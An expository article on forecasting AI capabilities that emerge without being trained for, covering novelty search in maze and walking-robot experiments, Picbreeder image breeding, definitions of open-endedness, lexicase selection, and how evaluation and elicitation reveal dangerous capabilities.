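# Forecasting capabilities that arise from training that never targeted them

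## What it means for a capability to be untargeted

An untargeted capability is something a system can do although nobody chose a training objective, task or data to produce it. A small example comes from the website Picbreeder, where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from batches of variants. One line of descent led to a recognisable car. Lehman and Stanley (2011) report in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the car's near ancestors did not look like cars, and that users had kept them for some other visual appeal.

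The idea comes from evolutionary computation, in which programs produce designs through repeated variation and selection. It has since become a practical concern for developers of large AI models, because a model may acquire a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause severe harm if used, without anyone intending to teach it.

### Objectives and dead ends

An *objective* is the score that a search or training process is designed to increase. Researchers in evolutionary computation call it a fitness function. The process makes candidates, such as pictures, robot controllers or successive versions of a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers). It scores them, keeps the better ones and varies those. *Direct optimisation* is search of this kind in which the score measures progress towards the skill the designers want.

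Direct optimisation often works, but it fails when the search settles on a *local optimum*, a candidate that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of training a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The first controllers all fall over. If the score is distance covered, the search favours whichever controller falls the farthest, and refining that fall is unlikely to lead to walking.

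A *deceptive objective* is one whose improvement leads the search into such a dead end. The term describes how a score relates to a goal, not whether a model lies. Lehman and Stanley compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which looks like a move in the wrong direction. That push is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, whether or not the two are similar. Some searches keep an *archive* of earlier candidates to measure novelty against or start again from. Picbreeder's gallery worked as an archive because users could begin from any published picture. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model or agent saved at one moment of its training, which lets researchers later test what it could do at that point.

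Nobody can reliably tell whether an objective is deceptive by reading it. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, with reasonable settings, will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their definition is broader than an older one, which covered small pieces of genetic code that score well separately but do not combine into the best solution. Direct search fails on deceptive problems by their definition, so the empirical question is how many of the goals people care about are deceptive. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that some specialists think the field has overstated the importance of deception, while another concluded that only problems with some degree of it are challenging.

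### The thesis about ambitious goals

Lehman and Stanley argue that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." A typical score measures closeness to the goal, but the stepping stones to a goal need not be measurably close to it. Humans, for example, descend from flatworms but bear little resemblance to them. A search that keeps only what already resembles the goal will therefore discard some of the candidates it needs. The more ambitious the goal, the less the score helps identify those candidates early on.

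Engineers can try to remedy this by protecting variety among the candidates, adding objectives, setting a curriculum of graded tasks, or letting candidates compete so that the standard rises as they improve. Lehman and Stanley reply that a curriculum requires its designer to know the stepping stones beforehand, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal. Competition often cycles or settles into a mediocre stalemate. The other methods still depend on the original score, so they fail if that score is uninformative enough.

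Lehman and Stanley look first for evidence in processes that have no overall goal. Technology, mathematics and art grow out of many people's conflicting aims, and natural evolution is not directed toward a final organism. Woolley and Stanley note that evolution produced flight and human-level intelligence without either being a prior objective. Even if reproduction is counted as evolution's objective, Lehman and Stanley argue that optimizing for it did not produce the innovations that interest us, because large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells.

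These histories are weak evidence for comparing untargeted search with direct search, because they include no matched attempt to reach the same results by aiming at them. They also leave out everything the process never reached. Picbreeder provides better evidence, since users who tried to evolve a particular kind of image with the same tool often failed. Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence still. In one simulated maze, novelty search, which rewarded only new behaviour, succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while direct search succeeded in three. Lehman and Stanley accept the mathematical result that no search technique can be best on every problem, and they write that novelty search is no panacea.

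Even if the thesis is right, it does not follow that giving up on a goal makes reaching it likely. Picbreeder's users found faces, cars and butterflies, but a user who wanted a picture of one specific object could not have got it by deciding to look for something else. Some recognisable image may be likely to turn up even when any particular image named beforehand is unlikely to. Experiments that run indirect and direct search on the same problem can settle when indirect search does better. A separate question is whether anyone can foresee what indirect search will produce. Testing that requires predictions made before the result is known, and success on the maze does not show that anyone can make such predictions accurately.

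### Three degrees of untargeted

Capabilities can be untargeted to different degrees, and the degree determines what information a forecaster can use.

At one extreme, the objective doesn't describe a wanted result. Novelty search scores a candidate only by how much its measured behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates, so the score contains no information about a goal. A forecaster who knows what is measured can predict the dimensions along which the search will spread. If the experimenters record only where a walking robot ends up, the search will scatter robots across the floor, and physics and the robot's build limit what they can do on the way. Lehman and Stanley also began with small neural networks and let them grow, so simple behaviours had to come before complex ones. But the forecaster has no reason to expect one new behaviour over another equally new one. *Position* (Sheth,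 Wehner and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a fixed reward, which at least gives grounds for expecting high-reward behaviour more than low-reward behaviour.

Other systems are trained toward an explicit objective, but on different tasks from those where the capability appears. Google DeepMind's agent AdA learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, and its training prioritized the variants that offered the most to learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that AdA gradually became able to solve a wider set of held-out tasks, which were not used in training, either at first sight or after a few attempts. Here the forecaster knows the reward and the range of tasks, and can reasonably expect improvement across that range. The order of the tasks in training also gives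 a clue to the order in which skills will appear. The forecaster still doesn't know which general skills the agent will pick up, or how far they will carry beyond the training tasks.

Whether a capability counts as untargeted depends on how specifically one describes it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, trained by playing against itself with winning as its objective. This training targeted strength at Go, but not the particular moves that human professionals would hardly ever have played.

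In the mildest case, general training covers skills closely related to the untargeted one. Practice at finding and fixing faults in code teaches much of what a person needs to exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes that Anthropic model's hacking skills to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, without explicit training for them. Forecasters have the most evidence in this case, because related skills have test scores and earlier models supply a trend. The direction of change is fairly easy to guess, but the date and size of any jump are harder.

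Whether a capability was untargeted is hard to check because it depends on what the developer put into the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that general-purpose models designed proteins through reasoning and code, with laboratory evidence of binding on five targets. Whether that skill was untargeted depends on how much protein biology OpenAI selected for training, which can't be inferred from the breadth of the models' other abilities.

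### Open-endedness as a matter of prediction

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in a way that makes surprise measurable. A system produces a sequence of outputs, which they call artifacts, such as pictures, scientific papers, or the checkpoints of an agent in training. An observer learns from the sequence and tries to predict later outputs. The observer's error in predicting output number $T$ after seeing only the first $t$ outputs is $\ell(t,T)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever is random in the system. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if two conditions hold.

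Novelty:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The novelty condition requires that, for an observer who stops learning at time $t$, every later output is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. The learnability condition requires that the observer's error on a given output shrinks as the observer sees more of the history.

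A television set illustrates why Hughes and colleagues require both novelty and learnability. If it displays uniform random noise, an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the pictures aren't novel. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, each switch is a surprise, but seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the pictures aren't learnable.

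The second inequality allows a forecaster to get better at predicting any given future output while the expected error on the next output keeps growing. Suppose the expected error is $T^2 - t^2$, which satisfies both conditions. An observer who stopped at output 10 has an expected error of 300 on output 20, and one who watched up to output 15 has an expected error of only 175. But the expected error on the next output is 21 for the first observer and 31 for the second.

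The verdict also depends on the observer and the time span. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs unpredictable but learn nothing from them, an engineering student would find them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject would find nothing new. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they count it as open-ended over that period only. They attribute the slowdown to the limited richness of its tasks and the size of its network. Since the observer chooses how to measure error, the definition covers whatever features that observer cares about. A safety tester who cares about a single skill may find it predictable in an otherwise unpredictable system, or the reverse.

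A system can therefore be open-ended and still have a fixed objective. AlphaGo had one throughout, and Hughes and colleagues still class it as open-ended for human observers because its play kept surprising experts, who could nonetheless learn from it. Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with systems that have a fixed reward, which fits novelty search well but AlphaGo poorly. They also argue that a safety certificate issued today may not hold for later, stranger outputs. That argument depends only on the novelty condition, under which outputs become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped watching the system.

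Large general-purpose models trained on a fixed dataset fall outside the definition of open-endedness. The model learned the data, so the data must be learnable, and an observer who also learned it would eventually stop being surprised by the model. But that observer would have to be able to model the whole dataset. Hughes and colleagues concede that such a model may look open-ended to people, whose memory is too small to do this, and that retraining on new data undermines the premise of a fixed dataset. Models that the definition excludes may therefore still surprise human forecasters.

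An open-ended system can become superhuman and still fail to acquire easy skills. Researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system can keep producing novel, learnable results without covering every skill within its reach.

### Ability, inclination and discovery

A capability is something a system can do under some conditions, whether or not it tends to do it unprompted. Most evidence about dangerous capabilities concerns only ability. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack networks in tests and gave it network access, and the model carried out multi-stage attacks.

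A model's inclination to refuse can also distort measurements of its ability. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models on biology, compared a pre-release checkpoint with Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 on questions about pathology and molecular biology. Those two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but outscored the checkpoint on the ones they answered. If a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right, it scores 7% overall but 70% on the questions it answered. The second figure is closer to the model's actual ability, though it may be too high if the refused questions were harder.

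A model can have a capability before anyone finds it. Testers depend on *elicitation*, the use of prompting, tools, computing time or further training to bring out what a model can do, and a poor result may reflect poor elicitation or the test itself. The AI Security Institute has also had to build progressively harder cyber evaluations since 2023, because a test that every strong model passes cannot measure how much more any of them could do.

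The same gap appears in the simplest novelty search. Because the search does not use the goal, Lehman and Stanley had to check every candidate separately for whether it had solved the maze. Without that check, the program could have bred a successful robot, archived it as one more new behaviour, and continued. Testers of a model in training can examine only its checkpoints, which are often far apart. If one checkpoint fails a test and the next passes, they know that the skill became detectable with that test between the two. Better elicitation might have revealed it in the earlier checkpoint.

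## Search that rewards only new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 and tested it at length in 2011 on two simulated tasks, steering through a maze and walking on two legs. It did better on both than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. Other researchers have since repeated the maze result, found conditions in which it disappears, and argued over what causes it.

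### One round of the search

The search starts with a population of random controllers, which in most of this work are small neural networks that steer a robot. A program runs each controller in simulation and records its *behaviour description*, a list of measurements the experimenter chose. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded only the robot's coordinates when time ran out. Two robots that ended in the same spot therefore counted as identical, whatever routes they had taken.

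The program then gives each controller a novelty score, which is its average distance from the most similar behaviours on record:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour among the current population and the archive, dist is the distance between two behaviour descriptions, and $k$ is the number of neighbours counted, which the experimenter chooses. A high score means that few other candidates have behaved similarly. The highest scorers become parents, and the program makes the next generation by copying them with small random changes. It also adds some candidates to the archive. In the original version, these are the ones whose novelty exceeds a threshold. The process then repeats, and behaviour already in the archive scores lower than it did the first time.

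Suppose a robot moves along a corridor and the behaviour description is a single number, the robot's final distance from the entrance. The goal is at 10, but a wall closes the corridor just past 9, and the only way round may begin at a side door at 3. The archive holds robots that ended at 8.8, 8.9 and 9.0, and $k$ is 3. A new robot that stops at 9.1 ends closer to the goal than any of them, so direct search ranks it above them. Its distances from the three stored robots are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its novelty is only 0.2. A robot that stops at 3.0 scores badly on the objective, but its distances are 5.8, 5.9 and 6.0, so its novelty is 5.9. Novelty search breeds from that robot, and some of its offspring may go through the door.

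The score contains no information about the door. A robot that stopped at 1.0 would have a novelty of 7.9, higher than the useful one. But the reward for stopping there soon falls close to zero. Once the archive also holds robots at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, another robot at 1.0 scores less than 0.1, while one at 3.0 scores 2.0.

Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) point out in *Agent Spaces* that Lehman and Stanley squared their distances, which gives distant neighbours more weight. The two robots in the corridor would rank in the same order either way. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) tested how much the other settings matter, running each setting 30 times in each of six mazes. Counting 15 neighbours, the usual choice, worked about as well as any other number. Adding random candidates to the archive worked better than adding the most novel ones.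 A search with no archive did about as well as the best versions with one if it counted few neighbours. The choice of behaviour description matters much more than any of these settings.

### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley set up the maze experiment so that the groups differed only in what they rewarded. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that worked as a compass towards the goal. Direct search rewarded a controller for ending near the goal, measured in a straight line. Novelty search rewarded it for ending far from where others had ended. A third group received random scores. The robot could sense the goal's direction in every group, including under novelty search, where the reward ignored the goal. Each group had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations, where one evaluation is one trial of one controller. A run succeeded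 when a robot finished within five units of the goal.

In the medium maze, a robot can get past the dead ends by weaving. Novelty search and direct search both solved it in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and direct search 56,334. Random selection solved it in 21 runs. In the hard maze, the robot must first travel well away from the goal. Novelty search solved it in all but one run, direct search in only three and random selection in four, so the distance score was no more useful there than choosing at random. Random selection doesn't push robots towards the goal either, so its failure shows that novelty search doesn't succeed merely because it removes that push.

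The walking task allowed many more kinds of behaviour. The simulated robot had two legs with six joint movements, and its controller sensed only whether each foot was touching the ground. Direct search rewarded the squared distance from the starting point after 15 simulated seconds. Novelty search compared the robots' positions at each second, so two gaits that ended in the same place could still count as different. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for direct search. The single best walker travelled 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with direct search. Novelty search found a gait with a repeating rhythm in 80% of its runs, while more than 40% of the direct search runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

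This is weaker evidence than the hard maze. The average gain was about 40%, and results from novelty search varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres. The two searches also differed in more than their reward, because the novelty score used the robot's position at every second, while the objective used only its final position. Lehman and Stanley defend this by arguing that an objective with the extra information would have favoured a particular style of walking.

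Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) repeated the maze experiment with 50 runs per method in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*. All their methods solved the medium maze every time, and novelty search was again faster than direct search. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 23 runs and direct search in none. In an added "super-hard" maze that combined the other two, novelty search succeeded in 14 runs and direct search again in none. Novelty search therefore still did better than direct search, but its success rate in the hard maze was 46%, down from 98% in the earlier experiment. Herel and colleagues had changed the type of neural network, the way it mutated, the sensors and the robot's movements, so their experiment can't show which change lowered the success rate.

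They also tried their own method, Sugar Search, which scatters tokens at random over the map and rewards only the first robot to collect each one. It solved the hard maze in 35 runs and the super-hard maze in 24. Sugar Search needs no archive or formula for novelty. But the tokens lie at particular places, so it still rewards robots for where they go, as novelty search does in a maze.

### Removing the walls

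Lehman and Stanley themselves found the limits of novelty search. They removed two walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could leave it and wander the empty space outside, and ran each search 100 times. Novelty search solved this maze in five runs and direct search in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the corridor example, this means letting the robot walk out through the entrance and across an endless field. A robot that stopped 1,000 units outside would have a novelty of about 1,009, and the next one could always go further. Inside a closed maze, the novelty score indirectly rewards learning to avoid walls, because a controller that does so can reach places that earlier robots could not. Outside, a robot needs no skill to reach an equally new end point, since it can just take a slightly different heading. Direct search did no better, so this failure is not a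 reason to prefer it.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) reports that the search can do badly when the behaviour description includes features unrelated to the task, so its experiments combine novelty with an objective.

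That remedy works in mazes. Gomes and colleagues tested it in 2015 in six mazes, including an open one where 99.5% of the space a robot could reach was irrelevant to the goal. Across the six, the highest success rates came from searches that either gave novelty and closeness to the goal equal weight in one score or treated them as two separate objectives. Both did significantly better than novelty alone. A stricter mixture, which gave a score of zero to the half of the population farther from the goal and ranked only the rest by novelty, did not do significantly better. In the most deceptive mazes it did worse than pure novelty search, presumably because it threw out the robots that had started on the detour.

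### Why covering the space helps

*Novelty search*, a 2019 theoretical paper by Stéphane Doncieux and co-authors, proposes that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. In a maze, the robots' end points would spread evenly over the floor. The program can only alter the numbers in a network and observe where the robot goes, so it cannot sample end points directly. On this account, novelty search solves the hard maze because even coverage of a closed floor eventually includes the goal. It fails in the unenclosed maze because the same number of trials must cover a far larger area.

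Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, found that novelty search favours controllers whose offspring behave very differently from one another. They tested this in the hard maze, on a robotic arm that pushed a ball, and on a simple mathematical problem. In the first two, they bred 5,000 extra offspring from each controller, purely for measurement, and recorded how much of the behaviour space these offspring reached and how evenly they filled it. Under novelty search both figures rose and stayed high, even after the search had reached the edges of the space. The researchers attribute this to the reward moving elsewhere as each area fills up, which favours lineages that can change their behaviour quickly. Like even coverage, variable offspring are an untargeted result, since no part of the score measures them.

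Novelty search works best if a small change to a controller usually causes a small change in behaviour. Otherwise, breeding from a robot that reached an empty corner would not produce more robots near that corner. *Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compared novelty search with algorithms that plan a robot's path by extending a tree of known positions into unexplored space. When similar controllers gave similar outcomes, novelty search explored much as those planners did. Chenu and colleagues say that similar controllers usually do not give similar outcomes, and in those cases novelty search's performance depended heavily on details such as the rules for discarding candidates.

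### What the experimenter already knew

Covering the maze floor evenly is useful only because the task is to reach a place on it. Doncieux and colleagues illustrate this with a behaviour description that records which way the robot faces at the end. A robot could produce every value by spinning on the spot, without exploring the maze. Lehman and Stanley chose the end position because the task was to reach a location, and they write that the novelty measure must fit the domain. Critics reply that the behaviour description therefore contains a hidden objective.

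Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, measured how much the description of behaviour matters. In their test, a point had to cross a 100-by-100 grid from one corner to the opposite one by small random moves. When the description contained only that point's position, novelty search took 63,440 evaluations on average. Each candidate also carried three other points irrelevant to the task. When the description included two of these, 21 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within two million evaluations, and 29 failed when it included all three.

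They then simplified the description by treating pairs of cells as the same. Folding the grid along the line from start to goal pairs each cell with its mirror image, which is an equally good place to continue from. This cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Folding along the other diagonal makes the space of descriptions just as small, but it gives the goal the same description as the starting corner, and only six of 70 runs succeeded. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that novelty search depends on prior knowledge related to the objective it ignores, and that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the original problem. Raisbeck and colleagues make the related argument that if what the search finds depends on the beliefs of whoever wrote the description, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the algorithm.

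Novelty search does use knowledge of the task, as the criticism says, but less than an objective needs. As Kistemaker and Whiteson acknowledge, the experimenter must know which features of behaviour matter, but not how they matter. In the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley had to know that the robot's location was important, but they did not have to specify that the route to the goal first leads away from it, which is why the distance score fails there.

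One of their tests gives a rough idea of how much the behaviour description contributed. They ran novelty search in the hard maze using only the robot's final distance from the goal as the description. The program had the same information as direct search, but it rewarded unusual distances instead of short ones. It succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, compared with three for direct search (or four, the figure the paper gives at this point) and 39 for novelty search with the full end position. Rewarding unusual distances instead of short ones therefore gained seven or eight runs, and replacing distance with position gained another 28. The two changes might have contributed differently in another order, but on these figures most of the improvement came with the better description. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall can be equally far from the goal, so you can't tell from distance alone that one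 of them has found a way through.

The amount of detail in the description made much less difference. When Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along the robot's route, the search did about as well as with the end position alone. They also laid grids over the maze and treated all end points in the same square as identical. With the worst of these, a four-by-four grid that allowed only 16 distinct behaviours, the search took about three times as many evaluations as the original and still usually solved the maze.

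Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing the description of behaviour by hand. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) has the program learn one. Raisbeck and colleagues consider describing an agent by the actions it would take in a fixed set of situations, which requires no knowledge of the task. They concede that somebody must still choose and weight the situations.

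### Keeping the objective but splitting it

If extra information about behaviour produced much of the gain, a search might do well by keeping the objective and drawing more information from it. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) tried this on two deceptive problems in *Objectives Are All You Need*. Many objectives are totals. A maze robot's score, for instance, can be the sum of its progress towards the goal at each step. They split this total into separate scores for the robot's progress in each region of the maze.

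They then chose parents by *lexicase selection*. To pick each parent, the program puts the separate scores in a new random order. It keeps only the candidates that are best on the first score, then narrows those to the best on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the scores run out. Suppose one robot scores 9 in the western half of a maze and 0 in the eastern half, while another scores 1 and 2. A ranking by total always puts the first robot ahead, by 9 to 3. Lexicase selection picks the second robot whenever the eastern half comes first, which happens half the time. A robot that has made a detour that lowers its total score can thus become a parent if it does well in a region that the others never reach.

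Boldi and colleagues compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate it has found for each kind of behaviour, and ran each method 10 times. In one problem, a chess knight must visit all 64 squares of the board without repeating any. A tour that misses one square scores almost perfectly, but a complete tour may look quite different, so the search can easily get stuck on the incomplete one. With the score split into 16 or 64 parts, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites. In a deceptive maze, all the versions with a split score overcame the deception faster than MAP-Elites, while search on the undivided score never overcame it.

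Splitting the score by place builds in the knowledge that place matters, much as using the end position does in novelty search. But Boldi and colleagues also split the score by time, for example into the progress made in each quarter of a trial. This doesn't record where the robot was, and it worked about as well in the deceptive maze. When the aim was to cover the maze thoroughly instead of solving it, results depended more on how they divided the score.

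Lehman and Stanley ended their 2011 paper by advising, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." The lexicase results show that this goes too far, since a search can reward only progress towards the goal and still escape the dead end. The problem is ranking every candidate by a single total, which eliminates those that are poor overall but have got something right. Novelty search is one way to keep them. Boldi and colleagues did not run novelty search, and they used a different version of the maze, so their results don't show which method is better. Several groups have tested the more modest claim that direct search on a reasonable-looking score can fail where a less direct search succeeds, and it has held up. None found that leaving out the goal makes success likely in general, and the five successes in 100 runs without the walls are evidence against that.

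### What a forecaster can predict

The uniform-sampling account offers a rough way to turn a behaviour description into a forecast. Suppose that a target behaviour takes up a share $p$ of everything the system can reach, and that the search spreads its trials perfectly evenly. The chance that at least one of $N$ trials hits the target is then

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a target takes up a thousandth of the reachable space, 1,000 trials have about a 63% chance of hitting it at least once. If the space becomes 200 times larger and the target stays the same size, the chance falls to about 0.5%. A forecaster who knew nothing about the robot's controller could therefore have expected the search to struggle once the walls were removed.

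Real searches will usually do worse at first than this formula predicts, because they start with the behaviour of random controllers and expand from there. The forecaster also has to know what the system can reach, which is easy to see on a map of a maze but much harder to judge for most tasks.

Specialists have made wrong predictions even in mazes. Kistemaker and Whiteson expected describing a robot by its end position alone to work better than listing eight positions wherever the earlier positions gave little information about the last one. This was true in the medium maze, and their results in several others were consistent with it. They also expected the shorter description to help in a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, but it made the search substantially slower. They suggest, without settling the question, that so many robots got stuck in the corridors that end positions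 no longer distinguished the promising ones.

The description also omits how a system produces the recorded behaviour. Lehman and Stanley's walking robots were scored on how novel their positions were at each second, and most runs arrived at a rhythmic gait, which the score did not measure. This was likely because a robot that keeps falling over can reach only a few places. A forecaster can look for such skills by asking what a system must be able to do to reach new values of the description. In the closed maze, one such skill is steering around walls. When two of the walls were removed, robots could reach new places without that skill, and the same algorithm with the same description seldom found the goal.

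## Aiming at a result that was first found without aiming

In the maze experiments, the researchers chose the goal before the search began. But Picbreeder's users had already bred thousands of pictures when researchers picked six of them as targets and set the same program to find them again.

### How users bred the pictures

In Picbreeder, which opened in August 2007, a small neural network draws each picture. For every point, the network takes its coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a brightness, plus a hue and saturation if the picture is in colour. The network's nodes apply simple mathematical functions. A Gaussian curve, which has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, makes a pattern symmetrical, and a sine wave makes it repeat. Each network draws only one picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

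A user saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more. The program then made the next 15 by randomly changing the networks that produced the chosen pictures, or by combining them if the user had picked several. The algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations. Users could also *branch*, which meant starting from a picture that someone had already published.

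Branching let a line of pictures continue after one person stopped working on it. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that the average published picture took about 20 generations in its own session, but 151 generations counting those of its ancestors. By August 2010 the gallery held more than 7,500 pictures, 88.1% of them branched from others. Most of the top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents, so a gallery that kept only top-rated pictures would have lost the ancestors of many later ones.

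### Six pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, replaced the users with a score for resemblance to one chosen picture. They kept Picbreeder's networks and mutation code but raised the population from 15 to 150. Each of the six targets had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. The score compared the brightness of each point on a 128-by-128 grid, and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. If $c_i$ and $t_i$ are the $i$-th of $n$ such measurements for the candidate and the target, the score was

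$$f = 1-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-e^{-5|c_i-t_i|}\right)\right)^2$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and a run counted as a success if it scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley also checked this threshold by eye.

| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations when targeted | Generations on Picbreeder | Nodes and connections in copies | Nodes and connections in original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
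| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 19.5 and 23.4 | 6 and 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 20.3 and 26.4 | 7 and 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 18 and 24 | 10 and 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 9 and 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 25 and 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 23 and 57 |

Complexity alone doesn't explain the failures. Warp has a smaller network than the Eye, and a user found it in five generations, yet no targeted run reached it.

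The targeted runs also had more attempts available than the users did. The Skull's line of descent ran for 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110 pictures, while one targeted run could try 4.5 million. Since the Skull was one success among many lines, it is fairer to count every picture the users saw. Secretan and colleagues put the site's total at over 140,000 generations, or about 2.1 million pictures, which is still less than half of one targeted run. The users did have an advantage over the score, because they could recognise a promising shape that did not yet resemble anything in particular.

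Even the successful copies were worse than the originals in that their networks were larger. Woolley and Stanley report that the copies of Simple and Crescent had two to four times as much network structure, and the one copy of the Eye had about 1.6 times as much. They explain that scoring by resemblance rewards small repairs to one part of the picture at a time, and each repair adds a little more network. The comparison is least informative for Simple, because the original came from Picbreeder's first generation, before its network had grown.

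One of the two objections Woolley and Stanley anticipated was that NEAT might be a poor algorithm for drawing skulls. They replied that NEAT had drawn this same Skull, and quickly. This shows that the networks can represent the Skull and that mutations can lead to it, but not that every other algorithm would also fail with the Skull as its target.

The other objection was to the score. To test it, they gave the program the correct network structure for Simple and left only five connection weights for it to find. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, after 353 generations on average, so the score can guide an easy search. They argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the hard searches worse, because the Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a stricter score would have rejected them sooner. This is a good reply if the search has to pass through pictures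 like those, but gradient descent reaches the Skull without them.

### The same picture from a different network

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts all the weights a little to reduce it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues used it to train a network with random starting weights to draw the Skull. After 100,000 steps, the copy looked identical to the original. Aiming at the Skull can therefore work, and the earlier failures came from the combination of target, score and algorithm. The network's structure also mattered. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the irregular network that NEAT had evolved, and succeeded only after Kumar and colleagues rearranged that network into regular, densely connected layers.

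The two Skull networks differ internally. Each node has an output at every point, so researchers can draw that output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the symmetry appears only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes the same regularity separately in several places, and entangled because a single part affects features that should vary independently. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*.

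Kumar and colleagues compared the networks with a *weight sweep*, which changes one connection weight in small steps, keeps the others fixed, and shows the resulting pictures. In the Picbreeder Skull, changing one weight opens the mouth and changing another closes an eye. In the trained copy, the sweeps distort the skull without any such pattern. They chose the printed examples to present each network at its best, and released all the sweeps so that readers could check the choice.

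Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, had earlier swept the weights of 13 Picbreeder networks and found some sensible single-feature controls in every one. They labelled the effects by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective, but paid workers who did not know the hypothesis labelled one network similarly. Twelve of the 13 were the site's most branched pictures, which were probably easier than most to vary in interesting ways. Breeding without a fixed target evidently doesn't guarantee an orderly network, since Huizinga and colleagues also report that most connections in Dolphin, a picture bred by users of the same site, alter the eye, snout, head and water all at once.

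The organisation matters because two systems with equal scores may differ in what they can learn next. For example, two networks might both compute $y=|x|$, so that no test of their outputs can distinguish them. The shared-weight network has one weight, $k=1$, that sets the slope on both sides of zero. The separate-weight network has a weight $a=1$ for positive inputs and another, $b=1$, for negative ones. If we then train both to produce $2|x|$, using only positive inputs, the shared-weight network changes $k$ to 2 and is correct for all inputs. The separate-weight network changes $a$ to 2 but keeps $b$ at 1, so at $x=-1$ it returns 1 instead of 2. If the target had changed only for positive inputs, the separate-weight network would have been the better starting point.

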